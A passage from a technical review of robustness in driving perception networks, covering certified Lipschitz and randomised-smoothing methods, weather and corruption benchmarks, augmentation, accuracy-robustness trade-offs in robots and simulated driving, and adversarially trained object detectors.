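Standard attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because the layer computes its weights from the same input it applies them to. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A developer whose perception system uses a vision transformer would have to replace standard attention to get a finite constant.

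Software can also get the constant wrong. Many programs estimate the spectral norm with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, L is too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues checked the published code for GloRo, a well-known method of this kind. The code could certify a digit classifier on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than that figure allows. Methods that approach the norm from above avoid this error.

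### Training for a wider margin

A one-Lipschitz network trained with the ordinary loss may have such a small gap between its top two logits that the certified radius is too small to be useful. To encourage a larger gap, Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct logit before computing the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose L is 1 and the target radius is 0.5, so training subtracts 0.71 from the correct logit. An image with a correct logit of 3.0 and a runner-up of 2.5 is classified correctly, but its certified radius is only 0.35. The subtraction lowers the correct logit to 2.29, below the runner-up, so the image counts as misclassified and training widens the lead. GloRo gets a similar effect by adding an "abstain" label, which has the highest logit whenever the lead is too small for the target radius.

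More data helps here too. According to work that Brau and colleagues cite, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. When trained with synthetic images, Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

One-Lipschitz layers also work for tasks closer to driving than assigning one label to a whole photograph. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses them in networks that label every pixel.

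### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, including a transformer, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value in many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

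Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius that is now standard. Suppose the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who changes the image by a distance s shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. In the worst case, the border between the labels is flat and lies at right angles to that shift, and the share falls to:

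Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label still has a majority while this share is above one half, which gives:

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5, the share is still at least 91% after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1.0. It can fall to 50% at a length of about 1.16, which is the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

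Smoothing is another way to limit the Lipschitz constant. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) shows that the same guarantee follows because Φ⁻¹ of the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however sharply the original network's output changes.

The certificate covers the worst change within the radius, even though the method uses random noise. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes this worst-case guarantee from probabilistic robustness, the share of random changes that leave the answer unchanged, and considers the probabilistic measure more practical where nobody is attacking the system. Smoothing estimates a share of this kind and converts it into a worst-case radius.

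### What the radius means for an image

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of one grey level on a 255-step scale. The noise used to obtain this guarantee has a standard deviation of about 127 grey levels.

A change confined to fewer pixels can be larger at each one. The same radius allows a change of about 17 grey levels to every value in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels. Covering that patch of a white sign with a black sticker would be a change of length 17.3, about fifteen times the radius.

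Cohen and colleagues note that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise, so σ can grow with the resolution. If the width and height both double, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ and the radius can double too. But √n, where n is the number of values, also doubles, so the change allowed per value stays the same.

### Coping with the noise

Ordinary classifiers fail on images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies of the training images. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* also trained the network on attacks against the smoothed classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 from 22.0% to 39.6%.

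Another option is to remove the noise before classification. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, learn to do this as part of their training. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Add noise to the image, at a strength that matches one step of the diffusion model.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image.
3. Classify the result with an existing network.

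The certificate still holds, because the denoiser and classifier together are treated as a single network whose predictions are counted in the vote. Methods usually use one denoising step. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) finds that extra steps can add randomness and lower clean accuracy.

The denoiser also makes mistakes and may add details that were not in the original image. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that leads to a misleading cleaned image, much as PGD searches for a damaging input, and train the classifier on the results.

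### Votes, confidence and frame rate

The program can't classify every possible noisy copy, so it classifies a sample and uses a lower confidence bound on p instead of the exact value. Hedayatnia and colleagues take 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allow a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.

The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. If the true p were below 0.9993, the chance of 10,000 unanimous votes would be less than 0.1%, so the lower bound is about 0.9993. The table shows the same calculation for smaller samples, and its last column assumes one camera running at 30 frames per second.

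| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Largest radius, σ = 0.5 | Forward passes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 | 300,000 |

In the ImageNet tests by Hedayatnia and colleagues, each pass uses a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. The passes can run in parallel, which shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

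Even if images are certified during development, the vehicle has to hold the vote on the road, because the guarantee applies to the vote. It could use fewer copies if it needed a label without a radius, but even 100 copies per frame would mean 3,000 passes per second for each camera, whereas a one-Lipschitz network needs one pass per frame. The standard procedure also returns no label when the vote is too close, so the vehicle needs a rule for those frames.

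Run time is a larger obstacle for driving than the confidence level, which is easier to improve. A camera at 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so an error rate of one in a thousand would allow up to 108 false certificates an hour. Hu and colleagues consider even a lower rate unsuitable for security-critical uses. But when the votes are unanimous, reducing the permitted rate to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius.

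### Current results on ImageNet

| Method | l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with noise training (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing with noise training (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser (Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025) | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser (Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025) | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
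| Smoothing with a denoiser (Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025) | 2.0 | 68% | 40% |
| One-Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues, 2026) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| One-Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues, 2026) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1.0, smoothing with a denoiser certifies almost three times as many images as the one-Lipschitz network. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 64% is uncertain by about nine points either way. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the two methods, but the five-point lead over an earlier denoising method could be due to chance. Smoothing can use large pretrained models as they are, which probably explains part of its advantage.

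The one-Lipschitz results come from two separately trained networks with about two billion parameters each. At a radius of 1.0, the network beats the previous best of its kind by about eight percentage points. The gain is smaller at a radius of 0.14, where the network certifies 41.2% without synthetic training images, compared with 40.7% for BRONet, a 2025 network with 86 million parameters that uses them.

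None of these radii covers the perturbations that adversarial training uses on ImageNet, where every value can change by up to 4/255. On a 224 × 224 image, an l2 ball would need a radius of about 6.1 to contain all of those changes. At the radius of 0.14, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each value by less than a tenth of a grey level.

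## Training for noise, blur, light and weather

Cars encounter fog and darkness in ordinary driving, and both can cause errors without an attacker. Houben and colleagues therefore consider corruption robustness highly relevant to safety, and suggest that adversarial robustness may be more a matter of security.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average:

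corruption robustness = average, over corruptions c, of the share of test images for which f(c(x)) = y

Adversarial robustness depends on the worst small change to each image, rather than on average performance across corruptions. The average is easier to measure, but a network can score well on it and still fail completely under one corruption.

### How benchmarks degrade images

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the ImageNet-C benchmark by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, along with snow, frost, fog, brightness and JPEG compression. The benchmark's rules discourage training on these corruptions because it should measure how a network copes with degradation it has not seen.

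The score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, the classifier from 2012:

corruption error = errors over the five severities / AlexNet's errors over the same five

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a mean score of 76.7 per cent over all 15 corruptions. Most of its advantage over AlexNet comes from being more accurate on clean images. If the formula counts only the errors that the corruption adds, ResNet-50 scores 105.0 per cent, so its accuracy falls slightly further than AlexNet's.

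*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same corruptions to street scenes from the Cityscapes data set. The average precision (AP) of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, fell from 36.4 on clean images to 12.2 on corrupted ones. AP is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the same detector kept half its AP. Cityscapes contains many small objects, which may explain the larger loss.

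Driving benchmarks now also cover networks that combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) introduced the RoboBEV benchmark, which has eight corruptions at three severities. For example, it simulates darkness by scaling brightness to 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3.

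*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines weather in physical units. Its fog has a visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres, and its snow falls at 5, 35 or 70 millimetres an hour. These settings are easier to compare with the conditions a vehicle is supposed to drive in. For lidar noise, *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) adds random errors with a standard deviation of two metres to 1%, 3% or 5% of the points.

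Most of these corruptions are simulated. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) imitates night by darkening Cityscapes images and adding noise, but leaves out headlights and their reflections on wet roads. *DRIVE-C* (2026) adds simulated glare, fog, rain and other effects to real driving footage at graded levels of severity.

### Stability training

Some early work on natural degradation came from image search, where small differences in compression or cropping caused neural networks to make errors. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames that look identical, but a leading classifier gave the label "fox" a score of 27% in one and 63% in the other.

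Their method makes a copy x′ of each training image by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel, then minimises:

loss = task loss on x + α · D( f(x), f(x′) )

D measures how far apart the two outputs are. For a classifier, it is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities. TRADES has almost the same form, but it searches for x′, while stability training draws x′ at random.

With the separate stability term, the task loss uses only the clean image. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained an image-ranking network on noisy copies as ordinary examples, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and 5,065 at 0.2. The noisy examples made the task too hard to learn well.

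The noisy copies double the size of each batch in the forward pass. To limit the extra computation, the team added the stability term only in a final phase of training and adjusted only the last layers, which worked as well as using the term throughout. In tests on near-duplicate images, the stabilised network beat the ordinary one under JPEG compression, resizing and cropping, which are all much milder distortions than heavy snow.

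In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared stability training, Zheng's method, with data augmentation on ImageNet. Stability training did as well or better against specific distortions, and it consistently helped against a broader range of distortion types and strengths absent from training. But Houben and colleagues report that Zheng's method doesn't scale to many kinds of distortion at once, which is a drawback for a car that has to cope with all of them.

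### Augmentation with styles and simulated weather

Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training set, usually with their original labels. The alterations can be noise, blur, contrast changes or blank patches. Some methods mix two images or search automatically for a good combination of alterations.

Training on corrupted images often has a narrow benefit. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study in which training on one kind of blur did not help with other kinds, and training on several kinds could slightly lower performance. Michaelis and colleagues cite similar findings for a wider range of corruptions.

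They tried a less specific change. A style-transfer program repainted each training image with the textures of a randomly chosen painting while keeping the shapes, so the detector could not rely on texture alone. The table shows AP on Cityscapes after training on ordinary images, repainted images or both.

| Training images | Clean | 15 corruptions | Densest simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
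| Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 |

Training on both sets raised AP in fog by 7.5 points and barely lowered it on clean images, although the training data contained no fog. The gain was much smaller on real photographs. A detector trained on ordinary daytime images had an AP of 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding repainted images raised its night AP to 22.5 and its AP in snow from 23.6 to 24.2. Real rain made little difference to any version of the detector, but many of the images labelled "rainy" show only wet roads.

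Training directly on simulated weather gives larger gains on tests that use the same simulation. RoboBEV uses the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines AP with errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed. Training on corrupted images raised the NDS of a detector called BEVFormer from 0.186 to 0.381 in simulated snow and from 0.252 to 0.364 in simulated darkness. When cameras failed, the score rose only from 0.315 to 0.327, because training on missing images cannot restore the missing view.

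The same paper also tested the approach on real night scenes. A detector trained only on daytime images scored 0.387 by day and 0.085 at night. Training with simulated corruptions raised the night score to 0.125. This 46% improvement, which the paper treats as validation of its simulations, closed only 13% of the gap between day and night. AP at night rose from 1.6% to 2.7%, so the detector still missed almost all objects. In real rain, where the gap was much smaller, the training closed about 15% of it.

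These results support using simulated weather to supplement real images of bad weather, but not to replace them. There is still little evidence from real conditions. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) notes that adverse weather is under-represented in driving data sets, and that researchers have not studied enough how modern detectors trained without such weather perform in it.

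### Bird's-eye-view and multi-sensor networks

The table shows how much of its clean NDS each of four camera-only detectors keeps on RoboBEV, averaged over the three severities.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Motion blur | Dark | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 63% | 66% | 93% | 45% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.517 | 52% | 49% | 79% | 36% |
| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | 0.377 | 55% | 29% | 65% | 17% |
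| BEVerse (tiny version) | 0.467 | 57% | 13% | 60% | 14% |

BEVerse scores higher than DETR3D on clean images, but the share of its score that it keeps in the dark is only a fifth of DETR3D's. A buyer therefore can't infer robustness from accuracy on clean images. Detectors that explicitly estimate the distance of each pixel generally did worse, and their distance estimates were least accurate in snow and darkness. Pretraining on a related task helped with most corruptions of image quality, but not with lost frames or cameras.

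Adding lidar helps a great deal when only the cameras are affected. BEVFusion, which combines the two sensors, scored 0.714 on clean data and 0.679 with darkened camera images. But its lidar-only version scored 0.693, so combining lidar with dark images was worse than using lidar alone.

*Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, reports that fusion detectors such as BEVFusion lose less than 10% under various corruptions. That may hold only while the lidar works normally. RoboBEV left fog and snow out of its fusion tests because they affect lidar too. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) explains how: bad weather weakens the returning light, adds false reflections and leaves fewer points on real objects. (The survey also credits BEVFormer with keeping over 96% of its score on the RoboBEV corruptions,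 but the benchmark's own tables give about 60%.)

Liu and colleagues degraded both sensors in 16 test conditions, including fog, snow, misalignment and sensor failures, alone or in combination. Six fusion detectors kept between 55% and 67% of their clean NDS on average. In fog, the scores stayed stable at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres but dropped sharply at 50 metres, so a test at moderate severity would have missed the drop.

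The same team tested four networks that draw detailed road maps from camera and lidar data. Snow hides lane markings and reduces the light that returns to the lidar. It cut the networks' mean average precision from 62–75 to 19–24.

Fusion networks can also depend too heavily on one sensor. On RoboBEV, BEVFusion's AP fell from 68.5% to 7.9% when it kept all its cameras but only the lidar points in the quarter-circle ahead. A version trained on cameras alone reached 35.6%, so the combined network had evidently not learned to use its cameras when lidar data was missing. Randomly removing a sensor during training can address this. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) describes one method that does this, MSAFusion.

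### Does training on small perturbations help?

The earlier traffic-light classifier shows why the answer may differ between noise and fog. Adversarial training removed its weights on 9,900 weakly informative pixels and kept those on the 100 lamp pixels. Suppose a lamp pixel is 0.8 when lit and 0.2 when unlit, so the midpoint is 0.5. The clean margin is then 0.3, so no change of less than 0.3 per pixel can fool the classifier.

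This training also helps against random noise. If each pixel gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 (ignoring the limits at 0 and 1), the lamp-only classifier's score typically shifts by 0.04, far less than its margin. The original classifier's score typically shifts by 0.4 and its margin is 0.795, so it misclassifies about 2% of noisy images.

Fog has a different effect. A standard physical model is:

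foggy value = t · clear value + (1 − t) · fog brightness, where t = e^(−βd)

Here d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog. The densest setting in the Cityscapes fog test is β = 0.02, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres. At this density, t is 0.37 for a lamp 50 metres away. If the fog has a brightness of 0.8, an unlit lamp pixel brightens from 0.20 to 0.58. This is above the midpoint, so the lamp-only classifier labels the lamp as lit.

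The change of 0.38 is about 97 grey levels, twelve times the usual limit of 8/255. Enlarging the epsilon-ball to a radius of 0.38 would not solve the problem, because the balls around the lit and the unlit lamp would both contain the same uniform grey, and no classifier can give that grey both labels. Glare can be worse, because it can drive a dark pixel to 1.0 and erase whatever was there.

A large change in pixel values often does little harm to a detector. Michaelis and colleagues compared the size of each corruption with the share of performance that Faster R-CNN kept. The correlation was weak but positive (0.45), so the detector tended to do slightly better under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but preserve local patterns, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels and does great damage. The radius of an epsilon-ball is therefore a poor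 guide to how hard a natural condition is for a detector.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attacks, also made a network's predictions more consistent under mild noise, blur, snow, brightness changes and small movements. The method trains a network to give similar logits for an image and its attacked version. On TinyImageNet sequences of slightly changing images, it cut the rate at which the predicted label flipped between images by 41%. Other researchers had already shown that attacks could defeat it. The test measured consistency under mild changes, so it doesn't show that the network would be accurate in heavy snow.

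*RESBev* (2026) reports much broader transfer for a method added to existing bird's-eye-view detectors. Training covered two gradient attacks, fog, brightness and lost frames, and the tests included five conditions not used in training.

| BEVFormer's score | Without RESBev | With RESBev |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| Fog (in training) | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| PGD attack (in training) | 28.2 | 50.2 |
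| Snow (not in training) | 30.2 | 50.9 |
| Dark (not in training) | 26.7 | 51.3 |

If these results hold up, they are far better than earlier work would suggest. But BEVFusion with RESBev scores slightly higher in fog (71.98) and snow (71.92) than on clean data (71.7), which needs explaining. The training also mixed attacks with natural corruptions, so the experiment can't show whether the attacks contributed to the gains in snow and darkness.

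The case for transfer is therefore reasonable for noise and other mild changes but weak for fog, glare and darkness, so a developer who needs a network to be robust to weather has to train and test it on weather data.

### Perturbation sets with a few parameters

Instead of letting every pixel vary separately, a perturbation set can follow a formula with a few adjustable numbers. PaRoT's brightness and Fourier sets work this way. Kouvaros and Lomuscio verify changes of contrast and brightness together:

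new value = μ · old value + ν

Here μ sets the contrast and ν the brightness. The network must assign the same label for every permitted pair of μ and ν. The resulting set of images can include large pixel changes while excluding meaningless patterns. As the earlier brightness example showed, this requirement can also be far easier to satisfy than robustness over an epsilon-ball, so a certificate for contrast or brightness is no evidence of robustness to attack.

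Kouvaros and Lomuscio place the formula in front of the network as an extra layer. The image stays fixed, and μ and ν become the inputs that vary. The researchers translate everything into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. These can show, for example, whether each ReLU is on or off. Given enough time, the method finds a failure if one exists. It also covers shifting and resizing an image, but they tested it only on a network for handwritten digits.

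When the inputs depend on only a few parameters, a verifier can also split their range into small pieces, which is infeasible when every pixel varies separately. Cutting μ and ν into 100 steps each gives 10,000 cases at any image resolution. Ghalan and colleagues needed only 16 pieces for fog, darkness and low sun, because a single number controlled each condition.

Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but is harder to bound. Each new pixel value blends neighbouring old ones, and the angle determines which ones. Rotating a 1,280-pixel-wide image by one degree about its centre moves the left and right edges by about 11 pixels, enough to replace black with white along a sharp boundary. A verifier therefore has to divide the angles into very narrow ranges.

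A verifier can use small epsilon-balls to help certify fog by placing them along the path from the clear image to the foggy one. Covering the unlit lamp's change of 0.38 would take at least 25 balls with a radius of 2/255, and other parts of the scene could require more. Each ball is centred on a partly foggy image that the network must already get right, so the network needs training on fog as well as on small perturbations.

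Even then, the certificate would cover only the formula. The fog model above assumes a uniform density, one fog brightness and a known distance for every pixel, so a proof about μ, ν or β does not cover the way real fog drifts in patches and scatters headlamp light.

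## What robustness costs in accuracy on driving tasks

Networks trained to be robust usually make more errors on unaltered images, which are nearly all the images a vehicle processes. Robust training can therefore make a vehicle less safe in ordinary traffic while it protects against rare attacks. The loss in accuracy depends on the task, the size of the network and the size of the perturbation.

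### Why the cost might be unavoidable

The traffic-light classifier in the section on adversarial training lost some of its clean margin when it gave up 9,900 weak but useful cues. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some tasks no training method can avoid such a loss. Their example has two labels, +1 and −1, and two kinds of cue:

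- One strong cue equals the correct label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise.
- Each of d weak cues is a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is a small number η times the correct label.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak cue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong cue. But an attacker who can change every cue by 0.06 hardly affects the strong cue, while moving the average from 0.03 to −0.03 and making the classifier that uses it wrong 99.9% of the time.

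After the attack, the weak cues look exactly as they would for the other label. When they disagree with the strong cue, the classifier can't know which to believe. On clean data, disagreement nearly always means that the strong cue is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. Under attack, it nearly always means that the strong cue is right, which happens in 95% of cases. Following the strong cue therefore gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. For any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ and any attack of size 2η or more:

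robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong cue gets 95% on both measures. More training data can't raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, also from 2018, found a similar pattern in practice. Among the 18 ImageNet classifiers it tested, the more accurate ones were fooled by smaller changes to the image.

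### The case against an unavoidable cost

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image data sets differ from this example. They measured the l-infinity distance between the closest images with different labels, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Data set | Closest pair in the training set | Closest test and training images | Twice the usual ε |
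|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |

Two epsilon-balls overlap only if their centres are within 2ε of each other, and all these distances are larger than that, so some classifier can give the right label throughout every ball.

The proof constructs a classifier that gives each image the label of the closest class. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change smaller than r leaves it closer to its own class, so the label stays the same. The example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* has no such gap, because any value of a weak cue can occur with either label.

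Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, but a trainer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues found that current methods generalize poorly from that sample. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random nodes during training, raised a TRADES network's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% without lowering its accuracy on clean images.

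More data and larger networks have also narrowed the gap. The 2024 record network for CIFAR-10 comes within two points of the clean accuracy that ordinary training achieved in 2017. A network of that size would probably be more accurate with ordinary training, so a gap remains. The evidence suggests that the loss of accuracy on standard image sets comes mainly from current training methods and limited data, but nobody has yet trained a network that avoids it at the usual perturbation sizes.

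### Robots and simulated driving

Driving and robotics data sets are often much smaller than ImageNet, and an error can affect what the machine sees next. *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) tested how much accuracy is lost on a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network uses camera images to recognise gestures that switch the robot on or off. A second network turns a flat lidar scan of 541 distances into one of seven movement commands.

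The team trained the camera network with one-step adversarial training at an ε of 0, 1 or 2 grey levels. Even a two-level change is invisible to people. Clean validation accuracy fell from 98.4% at ε = 0 to 92.8% at ε = 1 and 71.9% at ε = 2. Over seven test scenarios, including direct sunlight and a person in a surgical mask, the robot misread 18 gestures at ε = 2, compared with 2 at each of the lower settings.

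The team trained the lidar network using certified training with interval bounds. The network had to learn never to drive forward when an object was within 20 centimetres of its front, under three increasingly strict definitions of an object.

| Training | Readings that count as an object | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Certified, level 1 | Three neighbouring rays under 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
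| Certified, level 2 | One ray under 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Certified, level 3 | One ray under 20 cm, with a wider range for the others | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The certified networks were immune to that attack but drove worse. This trade-off may not have been necessary, because a few lines of conventional code could enforce the same rule without retraining by checking the distances and blocking forward commands. Such a simple check can't enforce a rule about pedestrians in a camera image.

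The camera network made errors in all seven scenarios, while the level 1 and level 2 lidar networks failed only when driving forward, close to the situations that the rule covers.

A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods reduce the loss of accuracy in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*. They trained 456 networks on three tasks, using larger networks, vision transformers (ViTs), smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. They included larger networks partly because of a theorem that fitting n images smoothly takes at least n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in an image, or about 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10.

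In the driving task, a network predicted the curvature of the road from a 160×48-pixel image and steered a simulated car. The training images came from summer and winter. Each network then drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. At the larger values of ε, no adversarially trained network drove safely, although the large network and the vision transformer did better than the rest. Adversarial training also caused many more crashes in autumn, which was absent from the training data. The car was not attacked during these runs, so they show how much adversarial training worsened normal driving but not whether it protected against attacks.

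The gesture task measured both. The attack changed each pixel by up to 8 grey levels.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, ε = 8, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

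(Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy here because the two figures come from different sets of images.)

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of nominal (clean) accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness "by an order of magnitude". Their gesture results don't show this, because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 25 points of clean accuracy and gained 75 points under attack. Elsewhere, they claim that the loss from adversarial training is ten times larger than the improvement from the newer methods. This claim fits their results better, but the lidar results suggest a smaller ratio, since wider networks gained a few points and certified training lost around ten.

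The results for the best vision transformer weaken the conclusion further. It came within about five points of the best clean accuracy and was almost as accurate under attack, though the attack, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, was weaker than AutoAttack. The lidar task improved less, and no certified network reached the 80% validation accuracy that the earlier robot tests suggested was necessary. These studies are good evidence that robust training can ruin a small driving network, but it is less certain how much accuracy larger networks lose.

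### Why detectors are harder to train than classifiers

A classifier gives one label per image. A detector outputs a varying number of boxes, each with a label and a position, and its training loss adds up two kinds of error over all the objects:

loss = sum over objects of (label loss + box loss)

An attack can raise either part, so training against one kind of attack may leave the detector vulnerable to another. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that make objects vanish, invent objects or change their labels. Non-maximum suppression adds another weak point, because a small change in confidence can decide which of two overlapping boxes the detector keeps.

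Scoring also requires matching predicted boxes with real objects. Under a common rule, a box matches an object if their intersection over union (IoU) is at least 0.5. If an attack shifts a box sideways by 8 pixels, the IoU is still 0.92 for a nearby car that fills a square 200 pixels wide, but it falls to 0.43 for a distant pedestrian in a square 20 pixels wide. The pedestrian then counts as missed, and the shifted box counts as a false detection.

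Without robust training, detectors fail almost completely under attack. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reduced a transformer-based detector's average precision (AP) from 42.1 to 0.97 with ten search steps at 8/255.

Segmentation networks, which label every pixel, give an attacker even more outputs to change. The epsilon-ball is a poor fit for lidar detectors because it is defined for a fixed-length list of numbers, and an attacker or heavy rain can add points to a lidar scan or remove them.

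### Adversarially trained detectors

Most detectors have a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a smaller head, which turns them into boxes. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Earlier work on robust detectors used ordinary backbones and added adversarial training only at the detection stage. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, instead start with an adversarially trained backbone. They then train the whole detector adversarially, using a learning rate ten times lower for the backbone than for the head.

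The table gives AP50 (average precision with an IoU threshold of 0.5) for the Faster R-CNN detector. The attack uses 20 steps of PGD to raise the label loss. Pascal VOC contains everyday photographs with 20 kinds of object, and COCO has 80 kinds.

| Data set and ε | Training | Backbone | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, 8/255 | Ordinary | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| VOC, 8/255 | Adversarial | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
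| VOC, 8/255 | Adversarial | Robust ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| COCO, 4/255 | Ordinary | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| COCO, 4/255 | Adversarial | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| COCO, 4/255 | Adversarial | Robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| COCO, 4/255 | Adversarial | Robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 |

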